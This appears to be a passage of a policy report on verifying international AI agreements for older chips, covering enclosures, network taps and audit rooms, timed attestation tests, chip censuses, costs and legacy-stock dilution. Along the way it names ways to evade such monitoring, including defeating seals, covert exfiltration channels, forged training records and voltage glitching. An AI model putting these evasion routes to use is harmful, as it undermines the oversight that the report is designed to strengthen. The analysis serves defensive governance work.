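The monitor is useless if the operator can unplug it or run a cable around it, so Petrie and Aarne would put the equipment in a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows whether anyone has opened it. A more ambitious version would disable the accelerator when it detected tampering, but a tamper-evident case is enough for verification and needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Methods from nuclear inspection, such as seals and continuous video, would be fairly simple to adapt. Attackers can defeat some older seals, but doing so unnoticed on thousands of servers would be difficult.

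Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need not fit a particular chip, but each repair requires breaking the seal. If 3.3% of GPUs develop a fault each year, the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, an eight-GPU server has a 24% chance of at least one fault in a year, and a rack of four such servers has a 66% chance. Air cooling is another difficulty because the enclosure needs openings that let air through but keep tools out.

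Petrie and Aarne knew of one prototype in April 2025, which measured power use. They set large-scale deployment by 2027 as a design goal, not a forecast. They think state attackers could probably defeat the best existing enclosures. Producing the devices would also take time, because checks with small margins of error might need one for every chip, or millions in total, according to an estimate by Baker and colleagues.

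### Monitoring the facility instead of the chips

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a verification system for rival states that do not trust each other's hardware. The system does not rely on keys inside AI chips. Cankaya doubts that two such states could ever agree to trust the same complex processor, partly because researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. This change leaves the circuit layout intact and is almost impossible to detect.

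The design treats an A100 and a Rubin chip the same way. If it works, whether a chip can attest will no longer matter inside a monitored site.

#### How recorded traffic confirms declared work

The system records evidence continuously and examines a small part of it later:

1. Inspectors enclose a group of servers so that all data enters and leaves over monitored links. On each link they install a network tap, a device that copies the traffic.
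2. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends the inspector only those hashes. A split optical fiber gives the operator the same signal, so the operator can check that the tap sends nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and lists what each part of it was.
4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a sealed audit room inside the data center. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, so the operator cannot substitute an innocent record.
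5. Computers in the audit room rerun the declared work and compare the result with the record. The operator, the inspector and a third party each provide their own computers, and no finding leaves the room unless the computers agree.

The rerun has to match exactly, which is hard because chips round numbers at every step and the order of additions affects the result. Cankaya's solution has the operator record the type of chip, the AI model's parameters, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. The audit computers can then imitate the original rounding, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters.

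Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsified 1% of the records. The inspector needs 3,000 checks for the same chance of catching one who falsified 0.1%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many chips the site has, but the amount of computation that could go undetected grows with the site. For 100,000 A100s running for 100 days, 1% of the records would represent about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if every record represents the same amount of work.

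#### Undeclared work inside a monitored site

Sampling tests the declared work, but an operator could run a secret job on servers listed as idle. Inspectors could look for this by metering the power the chips draw and comparing it with what the declared work should need. Baker and colleagues caution that such measurements are imprecise and best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared work.

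A secret job is also of limited use if its results cannot leave the building. The taps cover the network links, so the operator would have to use a hidden channel such as radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep these channels below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At 1 kilobit per second, smuggling out a model with 100 billion parameters at 16-bit precision would take about 50 years. But the same channel could carry about 30 tokens of text a second, which is enough for the answers of a model running secretly inside. This defense therefore protects much better against the theft of a secretly trained model than against the secret use of a model inside the building.

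#### Monitoring training runs

Ordinary inference is easier to monitor than training. A group of a few hundred chips can run a model by itself, and little more than text goes in or out. Training spreads over many such groups, so inspectors must either enclose the whole cluster or tap its internal links, which carry far more data. Enclosing a whole cluster of old chips is plausible, since 10,000 A100s draw only about ten megawatts.

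Auditors could check a training run by repeating random segments of it, each starting from a saved copy of the model. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might forge a training record without doing the computation, and that the tests against such forgeries need further work.

#### How ready the system is

Some of the parts are already on the market; the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. Several other parts do not exist yet, such as a filter in fixed circuitry that would remove hidden messages from network traffic. The inspectors also need physical control of the site, including guards or cameras, checks on everyone who enters, and inspection of the cabling. Cankaya's paper is a working draft that invites corrections.

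False alarms are another open problem. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a random memory error, and the parties would need an agreed procedure for finding out which. False alarms could be a particular nuisance with worn hardware.

### Timed tests in software

Software-only attestation requires no added hardware in the server. An inspector sends a challenge that the expected chip can answer in time only if it runs the expected code. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues developed such a test for the A100 in *SAGE* (2022).

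A trusted program on the server's CPU sends the GPU a set of random numbers. A test program on the GPU combines them with its own code, which it reads in an unpredictable order, and returns a checksum. The calculation occupies every processing unit and leaves almost no spare capacity. If the operator has altered the test program, it will either return the wrong checksum or need extra instructions to produce the right one, which delay its response. If the checksum is correct and arrives on time, the GPU and the trusted program agree on an encryption key. The GPU then checks the program that the user wants to run and starts it.

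In 100 trials, the test took an average of 0.4941 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.4964 seconds, which they expect an honest GPU to exceed about once in 200 tests. When they inserted a single instruction that did nothing, the shortest time rose to 0.4966 seconds, just above the threshold.

*SAGE* achieved this result, its best for detection, with a version that lacked a defense against one important attack, in which the operator runs an altered copy of the test program while computing the checksum from the original. The defense is to have the program rewrite part of itself as it runs. With it, the GPU reached only 75% of its peak speed, which leaves an attacker room to hide extra instructions. Another version restored full speed, but checking one 12-second answer took the CPU between 8 and 39 minutes, too long to be practical.

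Its assumptions are also demanding. The inspector must know the GPU's exact model and clock speed, the GPU's driver must be genuine, and the operator must not physically attack the chip or use a faster GPU in the same machine to compute the answers. The trusted program runs inside Intel's SGX, a protected area of the CPU that outsiders check through Intel's attestation. Although the A100 needs no secret key, the method still relies on one in the CPU, and researchers have broken SGX's protection several times.

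A newer keyless method, *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), detected malicious code as short as one instruction on ARM processors. It has not been shown to work on GPUs, and Cankaya notes that it needs a trusted timing device right next to the processor.

#### Tests of free memory

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the inspector can trust the server. In its most practical test, the inspector fills most of a GPU's memory with random data, then requests calculations on that data at unpredictable times. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer comes late. On an H100 holding 60 GB of test data, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds. A 72-billion-parameter language model forced some of the test data out of memory and caused a visible delay.

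Inspectors could use such a test to confirm that old chips are idle, as an agreement might require, but they would have to fill nearly all of each chip's memory. If they filled only 60 GB of an 80 GB chip, 20 GB would remain, and as few as 80 such chips could hold a 100-billion-parameter model during training. Monfared and colleagues tested the H100 and the T4, an older, smaller chip, but not the A100. They give no error rates and do not claim to prove which program a chip is running.

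#### Fingerprints of individual chips

Timing can also help identify a chip. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the memory. The pattern distinguished a V100 from an H200 and a B200, and it barely changed on a gaming card during six hours of heavy use. Their test for telling individual chips apart was perfectly accurate, but it compared two different products, and they rely on earlier research for the claim that timing can distinguish two chips of the same model.

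They also estimated locations from network delays. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a machine is near the sender. A slow reply doesn't prove that the machine is far away, because its operator can add delay. Measurements from 167 points placed the V100 within 270 kilometers of its declared site.

Fingerprinting could help inspectors keep a register of V100s and recognize the same chips later, but it does not check their firmware or show what they have been used for. It also works best with a cooperative operator, because someone with full control of the server could refuse the test or perhaps return a fingerprint recorded earlier.

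### Census, inspection and recall

Technical checks require a list of chips to check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a one-time census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. Owners would register their chips, and inspectors would visit random samples to confirm that each chip was still there and not part of an undeclared cluster. Governments would recall some chips for retrofitting. Aarne and Petrie favor a low threshold for registration, because a register is cheap and would make it easier to tighten oversight if old chips proved more dangerous than expected.

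By the same sampling formula, if 10,000 of a million registered chips were missing, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. It is harder to tell whether the register was complete to begin with. Public estimates of the number of Ampere chips range from about 1 million to 2.6 million, so a census that found 1.5 million might have missed anywhere from none to about a million. Nvidia's delivery records would narrow the range, but they do not cover resales.

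#### Who owns the chips

Concentrated ownership would make a census easier. Inspectors could start with the records of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, whose combined share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

These figures cover all AI chips, so they mostly reflect recent purchases, and Epoch AI's ownership data are weaker for the years before 2023, when makers sold many of the A100s. The rise from 63% to 71% suggests that ownership is less concentrated for older chips than for new ones. If the five companies own 63% of a million A100s, other owners have 370,000, which could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A verifier also needs to know who is using the chips, which ownership data don't show because cloud companies rent out much of their hardware.

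#### Moving old chips into monitored sites

Governments could also require owners to move old chips into a small number of monitored buildings. This would help the facility-level system most, because guards, shielding and an audit room cost nearly as much for a small site as for a large one. Inspectors would need 100 secure perimeters for 10,000 A100s scattered over 100 machine rooms, but only one if the same chips were in a single ten-megawatt hall.

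Consolidation has its own risks. Chips can disappear during the move, and universities and small companies would lose direct control of their machines. Consolidation also turns scattered chips into a large cluster, so if the agreement collapsed, a state hosting 100,000 A100s in one place could immediately start a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Cost compared with the chip's remaining value

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that owners would accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% ordinarily, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support. These percentages allow much less money for monitoring an old chip than a new one.

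If an A100 stays in service for two more years and customers rent it 60% of the time, it will earn its owner about $8,000 after running costs. This assumes the December 2025 rent of $1.35 an hour and running costs of $0.35 an hour. At half that rent, it would earn about $1,000. The table applies the limits to these values and to a new H100 at $25,000.

| | New H100 | A100 at the December 2025 rent | A100 at half that rent |
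|---|---|---|---|
| Value per chip | $25,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% of value | $250 | $80 | $10 |
| 5% of value | $1,250 | $400 | $50 |
| 10% of value | $2,500 | $800 | $100 |
| 20% of value | $5,000 | $1,600 | $200 |

A monitor that cost $1,250 per chip would meet the 5% limit on a new H100. On an A100 it would cost 16% of the chip's remaining value, and at half the rent it would cost more than the chip was worth, so a government would do better to buy the chips and destroy them. Monitors for a million A100s would cost $1.25 billion. Buying the chips at their remaining value would cost about $8 billion at the higher rent and $1 billion at the lower one. By comparison, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

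The limits reflect what owners might tolerate, which is a poor measure of what verification is worth to everyone else. A chip keeps its computing power as its price falls, so a government worried about absolute capability might pay for monitors that no owner would buy voluntarily.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Retrofits, facility monitoring and timed tests don't work on undeclared chips, because inspectors must first know where the chips are. Random inspection also misses these chips if the sample comes only from the register. If undeclared chips generated training text for a monitored site, the taps would record the text but not which hardware produced it.

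Aarne and Petrie concede that a census could miss secret government data centers, especially if a government pressed companies to falsify their records. They expect the missing computing power to be comparable to other minor sources, such as gaming cards. That is only partly reassuring, since a state could plausibly buy enough gaming cards for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The remaining methods involve finding the people, buildings and money behind a project. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing chips from the factory to their destruction, but expect this to be difficult for chips already sold. Satellite images and site inspections can reveal large data centers, but are less effective when a run is divided among many small clusters. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence agencies can expose a secret project whatever chips it uses. Intelligence agencies can also work without the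 suspected state's cooperation.

How reliable these methods are depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal those people are. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. A group that copied published methods on 10,000 old A100s could probably manage with far fewer people, so fewer might report it.

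## When the sunset clock starts and what would slow it

Legacy chips' share of the world's computing power will start to fall only once nearly all new accelerators ship with attestation that works across a large cluster and their owners keep it on. This had not happened by December 2026, four years after Nvidia began selling chips with the hardware for attestation. If it happened at the start of 2027, and the world's computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the legacy share would fall to 10% in mid-2029 and 1% in early 2032. Slower growth would delay those dates, incomplete adoption could keep the share well above 1%, and a ban on making new chips would stop it from falling.

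### Published versions of the argument

In the most detailed estimate, Petrie and Aarne calculate that accelerators with built-in monitoring hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from when a chipmaker starts work on the hardware. They treat this delay as a drawback of building the hardware in, and discuss retrofits as a faster route. They do not conclude that verifiers can ignore old chips in the meantime.

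*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic estimate of 2 to 5 years for new chips with stronger security, "including the time it takes to saturate the compute stock". If design and production took 1 to 4 of those years, as Petrie and Aarne assume, only one year would remain for replacing old chips. With computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, old chips would still provide 40% of it after that year.

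Other proposals cover the transition in less detail. *Memo* (2024) briefly outlines the hardware that Petrie and Aarne later described and lists what regulators could do with it "if implemented in all high-performance AI accelerators". Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips record occasional snapshots of the models they train. Some chips would have to be exempt at first, but governments would press owners to enroll more of them over time, so coverage would grow through persuasion as well as replacement.

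Aarne and Petrie give a reason to tolerate some leftover old chips. Better algorithms help owners of large clusters as well as small ones, so the best-equipped developers should stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. On this view, an agreement needs to govern only the frontier as it advances, and old chips matter less as they fall behind it. The argument assumes that the frontier keeps advancing and that defenders can turn their lead into working defenses.

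O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the longer these mechanisms take to arrive, the larger the pool of chips without them will be. They therefore consider retrofits especially valuable and major changes to chip designs less promising.

This warning is compatible with the sunset argument, but it concerns the absolute size of the legacy stock instead of its share. If the start slips by two years, the legacy share reaches any given level two years later, and at 2.5-fold annual growth the legacy stock is 6.25 times as large. Extending the earlier estimate of 45 million H100-equivalents in September 2026 gives about 57 million at the start of 2027 and 350 million at the start of 2029. All of that computing power would count as legacy stock if nobody turned attestation on before then.

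### Where 3.7 to 7.9 years comes from

Petrie and Aarne add together two periods. They roughly estimate that makers will need 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, but they cite reports that a major change takes about three years. They then allow 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier development. Counting from April 2025, when they published the estimate, the second period would end between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

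Petrie and Aarne attribute the second period to Epoch AI, but their reference and chart are for its series on installed Nvidia computing power, which tracks dilution. The numbers match Epoch AI's separate study of frontier lifespans, where the median is 2.7 years for all completed lifespans and 3.9 years for the V100 and newer designs. Petrie and Aarne probably used the lifespan study and cited the wrong page.

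A range between two medians is a poor measure of how much individual designs vary. Old chips remain in frontier training until the last old design leaves, so the longest lifespan matters more than the median. Petrie and Aarne start the clock when the new generation launches, while Epoch AI starts it when the old design comes out. A design released 18 months before its successor has therefore already used 18 months of its lifespan when the successor arrives.

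The table shows how these choices change the estimate.

| Basis for the second period | Time to displace old chips | Total with 1 to 4 years for design |
|---|---|---|
| The two medians, as Petrie and Aarne use them | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Full range for the V100 and newer designs | 2.3 to 4.5 years | 3.3 to 8.5 years |
| Full range for all designs | 0.6 to 4.5 years | 1.6 to 8.5 years |
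| The two medians, minus 18 months | 1.2 to 2.4 years | 2.2 to 6.4 years |

The published range is reasonable as a rough guide, but the evidence does not support stating it to a tenth of a year. It also covers only frontier use, and companies can keep chips for other work much longer. Petrie and Aarne expect that AI development after 2030 may still run on hardware installed between 2025 and 2030, which is one reason they wanted their system ready by 2027.

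Nvidia has already done much of the design work for ordinary attestation, which its Vera Rubin racks support across 72 GPUs. How long the rest takes depends mostly on other chipmakers and on the chips' owners.

### Start dates and growth rates

The H100 shows why the clock should not start when the first chip capable of attestation is released. If a verifier had started it at the H100's release in late 2022 and assumed growth of 3.3-fold a year, the share formula would have put the legacy stock below 1% by late 2026. That is fairly close to the actual share of chips that lack the hardware, which is about 1.6% of computing power. But for claims about training runs, chips with attestation turned off also count as legacy. Most owners of newer chips probably leave it off, so the legacy stock is still a majority of the total.

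The next table assumes that all chips sold before the start date are legacy stock, all chips sold afterwards attest, and none are retired. Each cell gives the years in which the legacy share falls to 10% and then to 1%.

| Clock starts in January | Growth of 2.5-fold a year | Growth of 2-fold a year | Growth of 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2029, 2032 | 2030, 2033 | 2032, 2038 |
| 2029 | 2031, 2034 | 2032, 2035 | 2034, 2040 |
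| 2031 | 2033, 2036 | 2034, 2037 | 2036, 2042 |

A start in January 2027 is unrealistic, because Google, Amazon and most owners of Nvidia chips would have to adopt attestation within weeks. The 2029 row gives makers two years to change their designs, and the 2031 row the full four years that Petrie and Aarne allow. The fastest growth rate is close to the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI measured over the latest year.

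Growth affects the result more than the start date does. Moving the start from 2027 to 2031 delays the 1% mark by four years, while a drop in growth from 2.5 to 1.5 delays it by more than six.

Owners could bring the dates forward by turning on attestation in chips they already have. If they did this for half the computing power sold before the start date, each date in the first column would come about nine months sooner. But many of these chips can attest only in groups of eight or fewer, and the oldest cannot attest at all.

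### What would slow the decline

#### Slower growth

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that the number of AI chips made each year could grow 1.3-fold to 2-fold annually until 2030. Each chip is also getting faster, with 16-bit speed growing about 1.5-fold a year between the A100 and the B300. If speed keeps growing at that rate, the total computing power of the chips made each year would grow roughly 1.9-fold to 3-fold annually. The low end is close to the middle column of the table. The slowest column corresponds to an industry that makes the same number of chips every year and improves only their speed.

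If annual sales of computing power stopped growing altogether, dilution would take far longer. With the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's sales account for 60% of it. If sales then stayed at that level, the legacy share after t years would be:

legacy share = 1 / (1 + 0.6t)

The old chips' share would take 15 years to fall to 10% and 165 years to fall to 1%. Over such periods, wear and scrapping would reduce that share much more than new chips would. Petrie and Aarne doubt that exponential growth can continue past 2030, because AI would need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

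#### Makers and owners who do not take part

The legacy share cannot fall below the fraction of new computing power that does not attest. Suppose attestation is available on 90% of new computing power, and owners turn it on for 80% of that. Only 72% of new computing power then attests, so the legacy share never falls below 28%. If even 5% of new computing power did not attest, the legacy share would never fall to 1%.

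More companies are designing AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have chip projects, so verifiers would have to persuade more companies and understand more designs. They also suggest that chipmakers have an incentive to cooperate, because governments might restrict exports less if they could monitor how buyers use chips, and chipmakers would then have more customers. But they add that governments might need extremely high confidence in the monitoring before relaxing existing controls.

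States can also withdraw. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that nothing technical would stop a country with its own chip factories from making unprotected chips again. This would create new legacy stock and could raise the country's share of unverified computing power.

Owners can reverse their decisions more easily, since turning off confidential computing takes only changing a setting and a reset. With 2.5-fold annual growth, the legacy share would be 2.6% four years after the start. If owners then switched off attestation on a tenth of the attested computing power, the share that does not attest would rise to about 12%.

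Petrie and Aarne describe a possible remedy, firmware that would stop a chip from working unless its maker or a regulator periodically authorized it. Auditors would approve a renewal only after seeing evidence of how the owner was using the chip. Makers might be able to send such firmware to existing chips. But an owner planning a secret run could refuse to install it, and someone with physical access to the chip might defeat the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.

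#### Security flaws

Attested chips could also return to the unverified group, because Baker and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to have irreparable flaws unless makers do major work, possibly including replacing millions of chips.

### A halt to new chips or large training runs

An international agreement might temporarily ban the production of new AI chips. The growth factor would then fall to one, and the legacy share would stay at its level on the day of the ban if chips of all ages failed at the same rate. With 2.5-fold annual growth before the ban, a ban two years after the clock started would leave that share at 16%. A ban before the clock started would leave nearly all computing power in the legacy stock.

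The number of old chips would still fall, but slowly. If 3% to 5% of them failed permanently each year, half would still work after 14 to 23 years. Even at 9% a year, half would last more than seven years. Owners who could not buy new chips would also have more reason to repair old ones and keep using them.

A ban on large training runs would affect shares less directly. Makers could still sell chips for running finished models, so dilution could continue, but it would probably slow because training and research account for much of the demand. OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and development in 2025.

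Such a ban would weaken the comparison with the frontier more. Old chips normally drop out of frontier training because the largest runs keep growing. If an agreement kept every legal run below 10²⁶ FLOP, 100,000 A100s could match the largest legal run in about 100 days, and they could keep doing so until the chips failed. Better algorithms would make the resulting models more capable, unless the agreement also stopped that research. The ban would also weaken Aarne and Petrie's argument about defenders, because law-abiding developers could still run many copies of existing models for defense but could not use their larger clusters to train stronger ones.

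The sunset argument applies to agreements that let the industry keep growing. Under a strict pause, verifiers would have to deal with the old chips directly. The agreement could permit new attested chips only as replacements, with inspectors watching the destruction of the old ones. Replacing a fifth of the original stock of old chips each year would clear it in five years without increasing total computing power. Some chip factories would have to stay open, so inspectors would need to monitor them as well.

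*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that retrofitting existing chips or servers with a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure would take 1 to 3 years, including design and testing. If governments started this work only when a pause began, the old chips could go unverified for much of the pause's first few years.

### Existing chips in proposed agreements

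The same work, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists centralizing and tracking existing chips among the measures governments need to prepare early. Aarne and Petrie want a census, a register and some retrofits. They leave states to negotiate how many unprotected chips an owner may link together. States would review the limit regularly and tighten it if inspections worked poorly or small clusters proved more dangerous than expected.

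*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests two ways to set a size below which clusters of new, protected chips could operate without other rules. The chips in a cluster would check that their combined speed was under the limit, and would exchange data with outside chips only very slowly.

One method would set the limit low enough that nobody could feasibly complete a dangerous training run by combining many small clusters. Regulators would have to estimate how much the slow connections between clusters would hinder training, which is difficult because low-communication methods have already greatly reduced the traffic. They would also need a safety margin for better algorithms.

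The other method starts from the old chips. If governments cannot stop someone from building a cluster with unprotected chips, limiting protected chips to slower clusters achieves little. Suppose a group could secretly gather 10,000 A100s. At 16-bit precision, they are about as fast as 3,200 H100s, so a limit of 100 H100s would burden ordinary users without stopping that group.

Dilution leaves the old chips' computing power unchanged, so it does not lower this floor. The floor falls only if old chips wear out, owners retrofit or destroy them, or inspectors get better at finding hidden clusters.

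Shavit's proposal relies on inspecting random samples from a directory of chip owners. Shavit estimates that if there were 10 million chips worldwide, a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But makers had already shipped about twice as many chips as the estimate assumes by late 2025, and the method works only if the chips keep trustworthy logs. Chips that cannot attest might have to be permanently attached to a host processor that can, another form of retrofit.

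### The US Chip Security Act

American export controls face a similar problem with chips already in use. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, noted that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department could reliably tell who held AI chips after export (CNAS, 2024). The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would address this with location checks.

CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes one way to meet the bill's requirements. A server estimates a chip's location to within about 50 miles by timing the chip's reply to a signal. The group says chipmakers could add this through a software update without changing the hardware. Such an update could technically reach many chips already sold, but that does not create a legal duty for their owners to install it.

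An update would help much less with A100s, which have no secret key to sign a reply. H100s have keys, but an owner who had obtained the chips illegally would have little reason to install the update. The government would also have to find the owner before it could enforce any requirement.

The draft bill covers a narrower range of hardware and functions than the proposed international agreements. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it excludes consumer hardware and postpones more intrusive measures, such as reporting on a chip's activity or slowing the chip down, until after a feasibility study. CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that the bill does not require mechanisms such as a kill switch, so it would not require the kind of firmware Petrie and Aarne describe, which stops a chip that is not regularly authorized.

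Location checks would help inspectors count chips and notice when some had moved. They would not start the sunset clock, because a chip's location does not show whether it is training a model.
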